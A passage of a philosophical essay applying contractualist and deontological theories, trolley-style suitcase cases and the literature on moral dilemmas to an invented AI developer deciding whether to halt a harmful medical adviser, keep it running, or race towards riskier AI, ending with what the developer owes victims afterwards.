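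The ex ante rule assumes that only the largest complaint matters, that a complaint depends on what people know at the time, and that nobody may object to a practice merely because it is bad for others. Its defenders might relax the first assumption. The subtitle of Frick's article refers to a way of counting the numbers without aggregating, which suggests some discomfort with ignoring them. Defenders would be least willing to give up the idea that we justify an act to people by pointing to the prospects it gives them. But if the number of people harmed counts for something, the case for Continue is weak, because it rests on a difference of 3 in a million in the largest individual risk, and Halt would save 60 more people.

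Defenders of the ex post rule care most about the idea that a death that is bound to happen is a real person's death, even if nobody yet knows whose. That idea explains what is wrong with Halt and Continue, but it favours Race only if we also assume that a complaint should be discounted by its probability and that the number of people who have it makes no difference. Without the discounting, the three options tie, because each might leave somebody dead. If numbers count, the discounted complaints of 8 billion people add up to far more than those of 40. Scanlon's tie-breaking argument, in which Carla's presence decides in favour of the larger boat, doesn't apply here, because a complaint discounted to 1 in 10,000 doesn't tie with a nearly certain one.

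Race therefore depends on the claim that killing everyone is no worse than killing one person, which must be among the least attractive claims any contractualist has to defend. Jussi Suikkanen offers a compromise that compares people's objections by both the harms they end up suffering and the risks they live under. This would count against Race as well as Halt and Continue, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of objection.

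### People in suitcases

Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, tests two versions of deontology that correspond to these ways of measuring complaints. Three people, A, B and C, are shut inside suitcases. Two suitcases are on a track, where a runaway trolley will crush them, and the third is on a footbridge above. Somebody has shuffled the suitcases, so no one knows who is where. You can pull a lever that drops the third suitcase in front of the trolley, which kills the person inside and saves the other two. Pulling the lever lowers each person's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3.

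Most deontologists think that you may not push someone off a footbridge to save two others. Here, though, all three people would presumably beg you to do it. Under ex-ante deontology, you may break a constraint when doing so is in everybody's interest beforehand, so you should use the lever. Under ex-post deontology, you should not, because you would be killing one person to save two others.

Kowalczyk argues that the ex-ante view goes wrong when there is more than one chance to act. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an essay on the paper, gives an example. Suppose it is noon, the trolley will arrive at 13:15, and everyone will look out of their suitcases by 13:00. You can use the lever now or at 13:00, but if you use it now, the two survivors will spend an extra hour listening to the third person scream. Waiting until 13:00 to use it would clearly be better. But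 by then you will know who is on the footbridge, and dropping that person will no longer be in everybody's interest. An ex-ante deontologist who foresees this has to act at noon and needlessly put the survivors through the extra hour of screaming.

If you made a plan at noon and stuck to it, whether you may drop a person you can see would depend on whether the plan was once in everybody's interest, perhaps many years ago. Someone who thinks it simply wrong to push a stranger off a bridge will not think that history matters.

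The developer could easily run into the same trouble. Suppose it discovers in March that all the adviser's fatal errors affect 1,000 patients with a rare kidney disease. As far as anybody knew in January, each of those patients had a one in a million chance of dying from an error, and now each has a 1 in 10 chance. The ex ante rule permits Continue in January and forbids it in March, though the adviser is as dangerous as before. Worse, the rule gives a developer that wants to keep the adviser running a reason not to find out which patients the adviser is killing, when a rule for companies should encourage them to find out.

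The ex-post view has a different problem, which Kowalczyk draws from a case by Caspar Hare. Next to the first track is a second, with its own trolley and footbridge, and three suitcases full of sand in the same positions as the three people. There are three buttons, one for each person. A's button moves A to the matching place on the second track, puts a suitcase in A's old place, and drops whatever is on the second footbridge in front of the second trolley. This cuts A's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to B or C. It would be hard to justify not pressing it, and the same is true of B's and C's buttons. But if you press all three, the person who was on the first footbridge dies and the other two live, as if you had used the lever. An ex-post deontologist must therefore either refuse to help someone even though helping would harm nobody else, or end up killing one person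 to save two.

Vaccinating children is similar to pressing the buttons. A doctor who vaccinates one child improves that child's prospects and harms no one else. A health service that vaccinates a million children does the same thing a million times. If each injection is permissible, it is strange to forbid the programme because someone is sure to die from it.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that cases like these never happen, because nobody in real life knows everything about a situation except one neatly limited fact. The objection is fair about the trolley cases, but companies do learn over time which of their customers are in danger, as in the kidney example, and health services do vaccinate people.

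Kowalczyk's opening case bears on the discounted ex post rule, although Kowalczyk targets forms of deontology rather than Frick's contractualism as such. It shows that judging an act by what will happen to some unknown victim can lead you to reject an option that everyone affected would want. A developer that chooses Race on this rule rejects such an option. Nobody's risk is above 4 in a million under Halt or 1 in a million under Continue, but everybody's is 100 in a million under Race. All 8 billion people, including the patients whom Race is supposed to rescue, would be safer under Halt or Continue.

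### The Dice of Fortuna

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms across people, and that the rest would forbid all action if they covered ordinary risky conduct. MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar argument against deontologists in general.

In their example, a sealed box holds a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. If the dice then show less than their average total, somebody's life will be saved, and otherwise somebody will be killed. They think that a deontologist has to leave the box alone, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the reason against killing is three times as strong as the reason to save a life. With even odds, shaking the box scores

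0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1,

and a dollar will not make up the difference.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary life is like shaking the box, since even a drive to the supermarket has remote effects on who lives and who dies. If the drive causes *n* deaths and prevents as many, it scores *n* − 3*n*, or −2*n*, and *n* grows as the effects spread. People will also die if you stay at home, but you will only have allowed those deaths, so staying at home scores better. The chance that today's drive will kill any particular person is minute, but Lazar's method, which they use to set up the argument, always gives such a chance some weight, and there are a great many of these chances.

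If any chance of killing someone rules out Race, whatever the benefit, then it also rules out opening a new office. MacAskill and Mogensen avoid this conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty of beneficence that focuses on the distant future. An act could then be permissible because its expected long-run good outweighed the harm. This would hardly help justify Race, because human extinction would destroy the long-run future that the developer was trying to benefit.

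Unruh replied in 2023 that acts like the drive to the supermarket raise no one's risk, because for all the driver knows, going out is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. If the constraint against doing harm does not apply to such acts, deontologists can permit them. This also seems to explain why remote effects don't trouble us in the way that poisoning does, since a poisoner makes things worse for a particular person, or at least for everyone who might drink the tea.

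MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a defence of this kind and rejected it because of a case of Kamm's. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose AI will make it impossible to brake for a pedestrian if more patients on board would die as a result of stopping. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still may not use it, for the same reason that the driver in Rescue II may not drive on. Many people will share that reaction, but it is less secure than the verdict on the driver. A town that runs ordinary ambulances at high speed also knows that they will sometimes kill a pedestrian, and we allow it because the service makes everyone safer. Kamm's ambulance seems wrong because somebody has arranged for it to run a person over.

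Unruh's reply would cover much of what a developer does. For example, moving its headquarters will change who is born and who dies on the roads, but it doesn't raise any particular person's risk. The reply doesn't cover any option in the invented case, though. Halt raises the risk to people who rely on the adviser, Continue exposes the adviser's other users to a risk that Halt would remove, and Race raises the risk to every person alive.

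A developer with dangerous rivals might be better placed to argue that the constraint does not apply. In the earlier example where racing cut the total risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 per cent, the developer lowered everyone's chance of being killed and did not set out to kill anybody, so its position was closer to the ordinary ambulance case than to Kamm's. The argument would fail if the developer's entry made its rivals hurry enough to push the total above 20 per cent, because its entry would then have raised everyone's risk.

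## Is this a genuine moral dilemma?

As before, suppose that switching off the adviser would be killing, because otherwise the developer can halt. The rules for comparing certain deaths with small risks disagree about Race. Perhaps one of the developer's options is right and nobody has yet shown which. Or perhaps Halt, Continue and Race are all wrong, and the developer faces a genuine moral dilemma. Many philosophers think that there are no such dilemmas.

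Sophie's choice between her two children is the hardest case for those philosophers. In the case of the borrowed weapon, two rules conflict and one can outrank the other. Sophie's conflict comes from a single rule, that she must protect her child, which applies equally to both children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes no sense to say a rule overrides itself. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical. The choice between Halt and Continue would be symmetrical if each killed 70 people. Since one option kills 40 people and the other kills 100, the choice is symmetrical only if the number of deaths makes no moral difference.

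### Two arguments against dilemmas

Sayre-McCord (2013) explains in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* that "I ought to keep the promise" and "I ought to break it" don't contradict each other as they stand, though W. D. Ross thought they were inconsistent. The contradiction of "Sophie ought to save the elder child" is "It is not the case that Sophie ought to save the elder child", and a believer in dilemmas doesn't say that. Opponents of dilemmas therefore need further premises, and they have two sets.

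Let *A* be saving the elder child and *B* saving the younger. O*A* means that Sophie ought to do *A*, ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ◇ means that she can do something, and □ means that something has to be so. The argument from consistency has seven steps.

| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*A* | Sophie ought to save the elder child |
| 2 | O*B* | She ought to save the younger child |
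| 3 | □(*B* → ¬*A*) | If she saves the younger, she can't also save the elder |
| 4 | □(*B* → ¬*A*) → (O*B* → O¬*A*) | If saving the younger means not saving the elder, and she ought to save the younger, then she ought not to save the elder |
| 5 | O¬*A* | So she ought not to save the elder (from 2, 3 and 4) |
| 6 | O*A* → ¬O¬*A* | If she ought to save the elder, it is not the case that she ought not to |
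| 7 | ¬O¬*A* | So it is not the case that she ought not to save the elder (from 1 and 6) |

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. Step 4 applies the principle that anything an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. Step 6 applies the principle of deontic (duty-related) consistency, that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. This second principle follows from two claims that sound like truisms: obligatory acts are permissible, and an act is permissible only if there is no duty to refrain from it.

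The argument from ability begins with the same two duties.

| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*A* | Sophie ought to save the elder child |
| 2 | O*B* | She ought to save the younger child |
| 3 | ¬◇(*A* & *B*) | She can't save both |
| 4 | (O*A* & O*B*) → O(*A* & *B*) | If she ought to save each, she ought to save both |
| 5 | O(*A* & *B*) | So she ought to save both (from 1, 2 and 4) |
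| 6 | O(*A* & *B*) → ◇(*A* & *B*) | If she ought to save both, she can |
| 7 | ¬O(*A* & *B*) | So it is not the case that she ought to save both (from 3 and 6) |

Here too, steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. Philosophers call the principle behind step 4 agglomeration, and step 6 applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". Anyone who believes Sophie is in a genuine dilemma has to reject at least one principle in each argument.

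### What defenders of dilemmas give up

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen both answered the argument from ability by rejecting agglomeration. On their view, Sophie ought to save each child, but it is false that she ought to save both. Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency" shaped much of the modern debate. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks that rejecting agglomeration everywhere is too crude. That seems right, because if you ought to feed your children and ought to pay the rent, and you can afford both, surely you ought to do both.

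E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead rejected "ought implies can". They have some support in ordinary speech, since we say that a man who has gambled away the rent still ought to pay it. But he could have paid it before he gambled, whereas Sophie never had a chance to save both children.

The argument from consistency is harder to escape. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the principle behind step 4. Read loosely, that principle might seem to imply that somebody ought to have wounded the traveller, since the Good Samaritan could not have helped him otherwise. A version restricted to the agent's own acts avoids that result, and the argument about Sophie needs nothing more. According to McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), Lemmon and van Fraassen accepted the principle. That commits them to rejecting deontic consistency, although Lemmon remarked that without it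 only truisms and paradoxes remain.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued against the broader claim that rules which generate dilemmas must be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. In a world where clients never lied under oath, lawyers could always obey both rules. The rules are therefore consistent by this definition, but that doesn't show which premise of the two arguments is false, or help a lawyer decide what to do when a client has lied.

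John Holbo's response is more useful to someone who has to act. Holbo suggests that the principles hold only in ideal worlds, and that in our world they are good advice to keep looking for a permissible option, though there may not be one. A developer that thinks its only options are Halt, Continue and Race should take that advice, for the reasons given in the discussion of missing options.

### How opponents explain the conflict

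Opponents of dilemmas accept that people feel torn. Kant, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, argues that a duty expresses the practical necessity of an act and that two opposite acts can't both be necessary, so if we ought to do one, doing the other is contrary to duty. Hay (2022), in *Kant on Moral Dilemmas*, argues that Kantians can and should still accept dilemmas, partly because oppression makes them especially likely for people who are already vulnerable. That reason applies less well to an AI developer, because a company that can switch off a service used by millions is not a good example of a vulnerable agent.

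Ross used the term "prima facie duties" for the basic duties that we have to weigh against each other. He held that they are not yet real duties, and that only one duty remains once we have weighed them. If he is right, the developer has strong reasons against all three options, but a duty to avoid at most two.

Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute, but that each contains tacit conditions that prevent it from conflicting with the others. His view resembles the specificationist view of rights, and Thomson's objection to that view also applies to his.

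Thomas Hill, writing from a Kantian standpoint, admits that a moral theory can have what he calls gaps, cases in which it cannot determine what someone should do. A gap leaves a person without guidance, but it is not a dilemma. If morality doesn't settle whether Sophie should save the elder or the younger child, it doesn't follow that she does wrong whichever she saves.

### When every option is forbidden

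The two arguments start from acts that Sophie ought to do. But the developer apparently ought not to take any of its options, which would make its situation a prohibition dilemma. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that the case against prohibition dilemmas is much weaker than the case against obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory.

Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, separates two senses of "obligatory". In the strong sense, an act is obligatory if it is permissible and no alternative is. Two incompatible acts can't both be obligatory in this sense, because each would have to be the only permissible one. In the weak sense, an act is obligatory if no alternative is permissible, whether or not the act itself is. When every option is forbidden, each one is therefore obligatory only in the weak sense.

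Vallentyne's example is a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. If a member makes two conflicting promises, the rules forbid everything the member can do, which may be harsh but is coherent.

Changing "ought to" into "ought not to" would not be enough, because one can restate both arguments in terms of prohibitions. Vallentyne escapes the argument from consistency by holding that an act can be obligatory in the weak sense without being permissible, so one of the two truisms behind step 6 fails. The argument from ability also loses some of its force. We expect "ought" to imply "can" partly because we want duties to guide action, but a duty in the weak sense, such as the club member's duty to keep two promises that can't both be kept, does not pick out anything to do.

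Standard deontic logic includes the principle that at least one option is always permissible. If Vallentyne is right, this isn't a truth of logic, but it could still be a truth about morality. A club's committee can adopt any rules it likes, even foolish ones, so it would take a further argument to show that the moral rule against killing is as rigid as the club's rule about promises.

### Is it enough to choose one of the least bad options?

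Michael Zimmerman argues that in the symmetrical case Sophie has only one duty, to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do. We already think this way about helping people. Someone who can afford to give to only one charity doesn't wrong the others, and someone who can rescue only one of two drowning strangers does nothing wrong by leaving the other. Marcus's view seems to imply that a doctor who can save only one of two equally needy patients is guilty whichever they choose. Patricia Greenspan, who is otherwise sympathetic to Marcus, finds that implausible.

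Such an answer is more convincing for failures to help than for killings, though it isn't absurd for killings either. If the driver of a runaway tram has one person on each track, hardly anybody would say he does wrong whichever way he steers, even though he will have killed someone. Sophie's case feels different partly because the guard makes her name the child who will die, which involves her in his crime.

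Earl Conee generalizes the reasoning behind this answer. He holds that an act is obligatory only if you would perform it in every one of the morally best lives now open to you. You can't perform two incompatible acts in the same life, so you can't be obliged to do both. Vallentyne objects that this assumes a comparative standard, on which the best available act is always good enough. The best available act may still not meet a non-comparative standard, such as "breaks no constraint". Anyone who believes in dilemmas already holds such a standard, so telling them to choose one of the least bad options merely states the view they reject.

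Sayre-McCord tries to supply the missing argument, and it is a moral one. It starts from a theory that allows dilemmas but also accepts that it is unfair to demand the impossible. Wherever the theory imposes two duties that Sophie can't both fulfil, replace them with a single duty to do one or the other:

O*A* & O*B* becomes O(*A* or *B*).

The new theory can otherwise keep the same values and reasons, and it makes no impossible demands, so it is better by the original theory's own standards.

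Sayre-McCord's favourite objection is that this describes a better morality, not the one we have. If two people spend the day working out what the law is and the evening designing a fairer one, the evening's work doesn't show that they got the law wrong. He replies that if they had spent the day working out what morality requires, designing a better one in the evening would give them a reason to revise their conclusions, because finding out what morality requires includes finding out which principles deserve our allegiance.

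I̶f̶ that reply works for Sophie, it works less well for the developer.

 

Sayre-McCord starts from the claim that calling Sophie's situation a dilemma treats her as a wrongdoer when she is a victim. A company that built the system and put it on the market is not a victim in that way. Fairness to the people harmed also matters. Sophie's children can blame the guard alone, but a patient who dies because of the adviser's errors has a complaint against the developer, and the fairer theory would excuse the developer at that patient's expense.

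People who disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist can still agree about what the developer should do. Sophie must choose a child to save, because otherwise both will die, and even someone who thinks she does wrong whatever she does can accept this. Michael Walzer similarly thought that a politician may face a genuine dilemma between serving the community and obeying ordinary morality, yet should serve the community. A believer in dilemmas can therefore agree with Zimmerman and Conee that Halt, with 40 deaths, is better than Continue, with 100, and disagree only about whether a developer that halts has wronged the 40.

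### Requirements that nothing can offset

Lisa Tessman gives the fullest recent account of why it might have wronged them. Tessman calls a moral requirement negotiable if some other good can make up for breaking it. Breaking a non-negotiable requirement causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can offset. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), an interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Tessman says that when two non-negotiable requirements conflict, the one you set aside stays in force, and you fail to meet it. So Tessman, too, rejects "ought implies can".

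Tessman begins with the psychological observation that we often judge we must do something without reasoning about it, and that this feeling persists even when the thing turns out to be impossible. Tessman thinks we should sometimes treat the feeling as authoritative, because weighing a sacred value against other goods can damage that value. For example, a mother who calmly compared the merits of her two children would already have failed them in some way.

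The philosopher Nomy Arpaly objected that people in such situations judge themselves to have failed while nobody around them does, and asked why we should trust the person facing the choice. Tessman replied that we want other people to find it unthinkable to do certain things to us, not merely to judge those things wrong. Only the person facing the choice tends to have that response, so we would lose something we value if we listened only to onlookers.

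Horror at the thought of killing patients is a sign of good character, and patients would prefer engineers who feel it, but a good person can also be horrified by an act that was right. A company also has to make the comparisons that Tessman thinks can be corrupting. If its board found the subject unthinkable, the adviser would stay on by default and 100 people would die. Tessman accepts that sacred values can go terribly wrong and need questioning. *Moral Failure*, Tessman's (2016) reply to critics, also takes up the idea that moral requirements can be unfair, a possibility Sayre-McCord wants to exclude.

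### Not knowing which duty prevails

Not knowing which of two duties prevails can feel just like being in a situation where neither does. McConnell thinks our behaviour shows that we usually assume one duty prevails and we don't know which. Sartre's student, for example, asked for advice. If he had been in a genuine dilemma, a well-informed adviser could only have told him that he ought to join the fight and ought to stay at home, which he already knew. People also wonder for years whether they did the right thing, and they would have little to wonder about if every option had been wrong.

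A defender of dilemmas can reply that the student didn't know whether his conflict was genuine, so it made sense to ask. McConnell answers that nobody has a test for telling genuine dilemmas from apparent ones, so we must treat every conflict as though it had an answer. It is then hard to see, he argues, what reason we could have for thinking that some don't. This is a good argument for looking for an answer in every conflict, but it doesn't show that every conflict has one.

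Most of the ranking rules favour Halt over Continue, so the developer has little doubt about which to choose. The constraints conflict, but the conflict has an answer, which makes the case more like that of the borrowed weapon than like Sophie's choice.

Race is less clear, because one method of comparing complaints favours it and the others don't. But uncertainty about which principle applies is still ignorance, and disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that no principle is correct. If the reasons for two options were only roughly balanced, the natural conclusion would be that the developer may choose either, not that both are wrong.

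A real company knows much less than the one in the invented case. It has no reliable count of the people its system kills or saves, and its staff's estimates of the odds of catastrophe differ by large factors. Its position is far better described as ignorance than as a dilemma. An ignorant company should run more tests and ask outsiders who have no stake in the answer, whereas a company that is sure every option is wrong has no such reason to keep asking. Believing that it faces a tragic dilemma is therefore convenient for a company that is about to launch.

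### A developer that chose to enter the race

Some people who deny that moral dilemmas exist make an exception for those caused by the agent's own earlier fault. Thomas Aquinas distinguished these from dilemmas that arise through no fault of the agent. In *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of a book by M. V. Dougherty, Mann finds powerful evidence in the book that Aquinas accepted only dilemmas of the agent's own making. One case concerns a priest who has a duty to drink the wine left in the chalice at mass and learns that it is poisoned. The priest has done nothing wrong, so Aquinas has to deny that this is a dilemma, and he does so by denying that the duty covers poisoned wine.

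Even a person at fault may have a way out. In the CCEL text of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, a man who seeks empty glory sins whether he does his duty for the sake of glory or neglects it. But Aquinas adds that he isn't trapped, because he can give up the motive. Some of the pressure on an AI developer is similar. If it seems to have no choice but Race because it is determined to win, it can give up that aim. It can't end its patients' dependence on the adviser so easily. Mann reports that Dougherty found no answer in Aquinas to whether every self-made dilemma has a permissible way out.

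Donagan also allowed that people can create dilemmas for themselves, for example by knowingly making two promises that conflict. He thought such dilemmas revealed no deep flaw in a moral theory, since the person had already violated the theory by getting into the situation. Suppose a developer has promised its investors a stronger model by spring and has promised the public that it will pause if its safeguards fall behind. If the safeguards do fall behind, it will have to break one of these promises. It should break the one to the investors, because it can repay them, whereas breaking its promise to the public could lead to deaths.

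The biblical story of Jephthah is a warning against keeping such promises whatever the consequences. He vowed that if God gave him victory, he would sacrifice the first creature he saw on returning home, which turned out to be his daughter. Aquinas implies that Jephthah should not have kept the vow, but writes in the next article of the *Summa* that people must keep every vow. Mann doubts that anyone has fully reconciled the two passages. Few readers now would doubt that Jephthah should have broken his vow.

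Hill denies that even self-imposed dilemmas are possible. However guilty we are, he argues, morality calls on us at each new moment "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". If a drunk driver's car is sliding towards five people and he can only steer it towards one person instead, he should do so. We can still hold him responsible for that death because he chose to drive drunk. Hill's view seems better than Donagan's here, because it places the wrong at the point where the driver could have avoided it, and because wrongdoers need guidance at least as much as anyone else.

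Much then depends on whether the developer was wrong to enter the race. A company that tested its adviser carefully before launch, and could not have foreseen that clinics would close, did not create its conflict by wrongdoing. If it told patients they no longer needed doctors, it probably is to blame for the conflict. It is harder to judge a developer that entered to be more careful than its rivals, because the argument for doing so was reasonable in some circumstances and self-serving in others. If entry was wrong, the developer can't complain, as Sophie could, that the choice is unfair. But on Hill's view, what it should do now doesn't depend on whether entry was wrong. Having entered doesn't force it to stay in, and a past mistake is no reason to choose Race if Halt is better.

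### Guilt and regret

Williams and Marcus also argued from how people feel afterwards. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel terrible guilt, and we would think less of her if she didn't. Guilt is appropriate only if one has done wrong. Since Sophie's guilt would be appropriate whichever child she saved, she does wrong either way.

McConnell replies that regret is enough, since we can properly regret something bad even if we acted rightly or had nothing to do with it. In Edmund Santurri's example, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain but has no reason to think the operation was wrong. Guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong, so anyone who insists that Sophie should feel guilt, and not merely regret, is assuming that she is in a dilemma.

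The reply is fair, but "regret" can seem too weak a word for what Sophie feels about her child, since people also regret a fire at a neighbour's house. Fives (2024) finds a gap in Williams's position too, arguing that it takes a further step to explain why a person should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. The obvious explanation is that people can still be harmed when the reason to protect them is defeated. The 40 patients under Halt still die, even if the developer was right to save the 100.

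A person can also appropriately feel guilt without having done wrong. In McConnell's example, Bill is driving safely through a snowy village when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy and is not at fault. But if he said that it was terrible but certainly not his fault, and that he owed the parents nothing, we would find this chilling even if every word were true. Adam Smith called people in Bill's position "piacular", meaning that they have something to atone for although they are not guilty.

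Guilt is therefore weak evidence for dilemmas. It is weaker still in the invented case, because the argument works only if guilt is equally appropriate whatever the agent does, and a developer that chose Continue would have more reason for guilt than one that chose Halt. A company also has no feelings. Its engineers may feel guilty, but the company itself can respond to the families only through its actions.

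### What the developer owes afterwards

Like the person who broke into the freezer for a steak, a developer can owe something even if it has wronged nobody. Ross thought that if you break a minor promise to help someone in need, you should make it up to the person you let down. Simon Blackburn goes further, arguing that a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda should still talk to Belinda and help her improve, even though the coach faced no conflict of duties. Sayre-McCord adds that disappointing a legitimate expectation can be grounds for an apology even if you had no better option.

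After Halt, the developer first owes the patients and their families an explanation of why it switched the adviser off, how many people it expected to die, and what other options it considered. That will be difficult if it never seriously looked for any. An apology should acknowledge that these people were harmed to protect others, which is different from saying that the company made a mistake. The developer should also pay for other care while it can still work, because that is worth far more than a settlement after a patient has died.

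The developer would owe more after Continue, because its own system introduced the danger. It should tell families which answer caused their relative's death, even if that helps them to sue. It should also correct the error and warn anyone who received similar advice, or it will be letting itself do further harm. Compensation for a death is always incomplete because it can't reach the person who died, but it can help support that person's children, and correcting the error can save other patients.

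The developer owes these debts even if it chose the least wrong option, and meeting them does not make a worse option acceptable. Budgeting for 100 settlements, for example, would not entitle a company to choose Continue.

If Race ends well, the developer still owes the public an account of the risk it took with their lives, and perhaps an apology. If Race ends in extinction, nobody will be left to receive an explanation, an apology or compensation. It would be perverse to count that in favour of Race, because the developer would have killed the people it owed.

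It is less obvious whether the missing compensation counts against Race. Arguably, unpaid debts are bad because creditors go without, and after extinction nobody goes without anything. The calculation already includes the 8 billion deaths, so adding the missing compensation could count the same loss twice. A single victim of the adviser's errors can't receive compensation either.

The possibility of making amends helps justify ordinary risks. We let people drive partly because they carry insurance, and we would be less willing to excuse a hiker who breaks into a cabin if he never meant to pay for the window. When one patient dies, survivors can demand the truth, courts can make the company pay, and engineers can prevent a repetition. Extinction would leave no one to do any of this. A developer that chooses Race therefore can't rely on a promise to put things right afterwards. It must meet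 its obligations beforehand, by explaining the risk, asking for consent and paying people for their exposure to it.

The payment alone would be very large. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people should receive compensation at a rate of £2 million for a life. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death is then worth £200 to each person, and for 8 billion people the bill comes to

8,000,000,000 × £200 = £1.6 trillion.

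Few companies could pay that much, and nobody would have to accept it. If people refused £200 in exchange for a risk of being killed along with everyone they know, the developer would have to explain why it was going ahead anyway.
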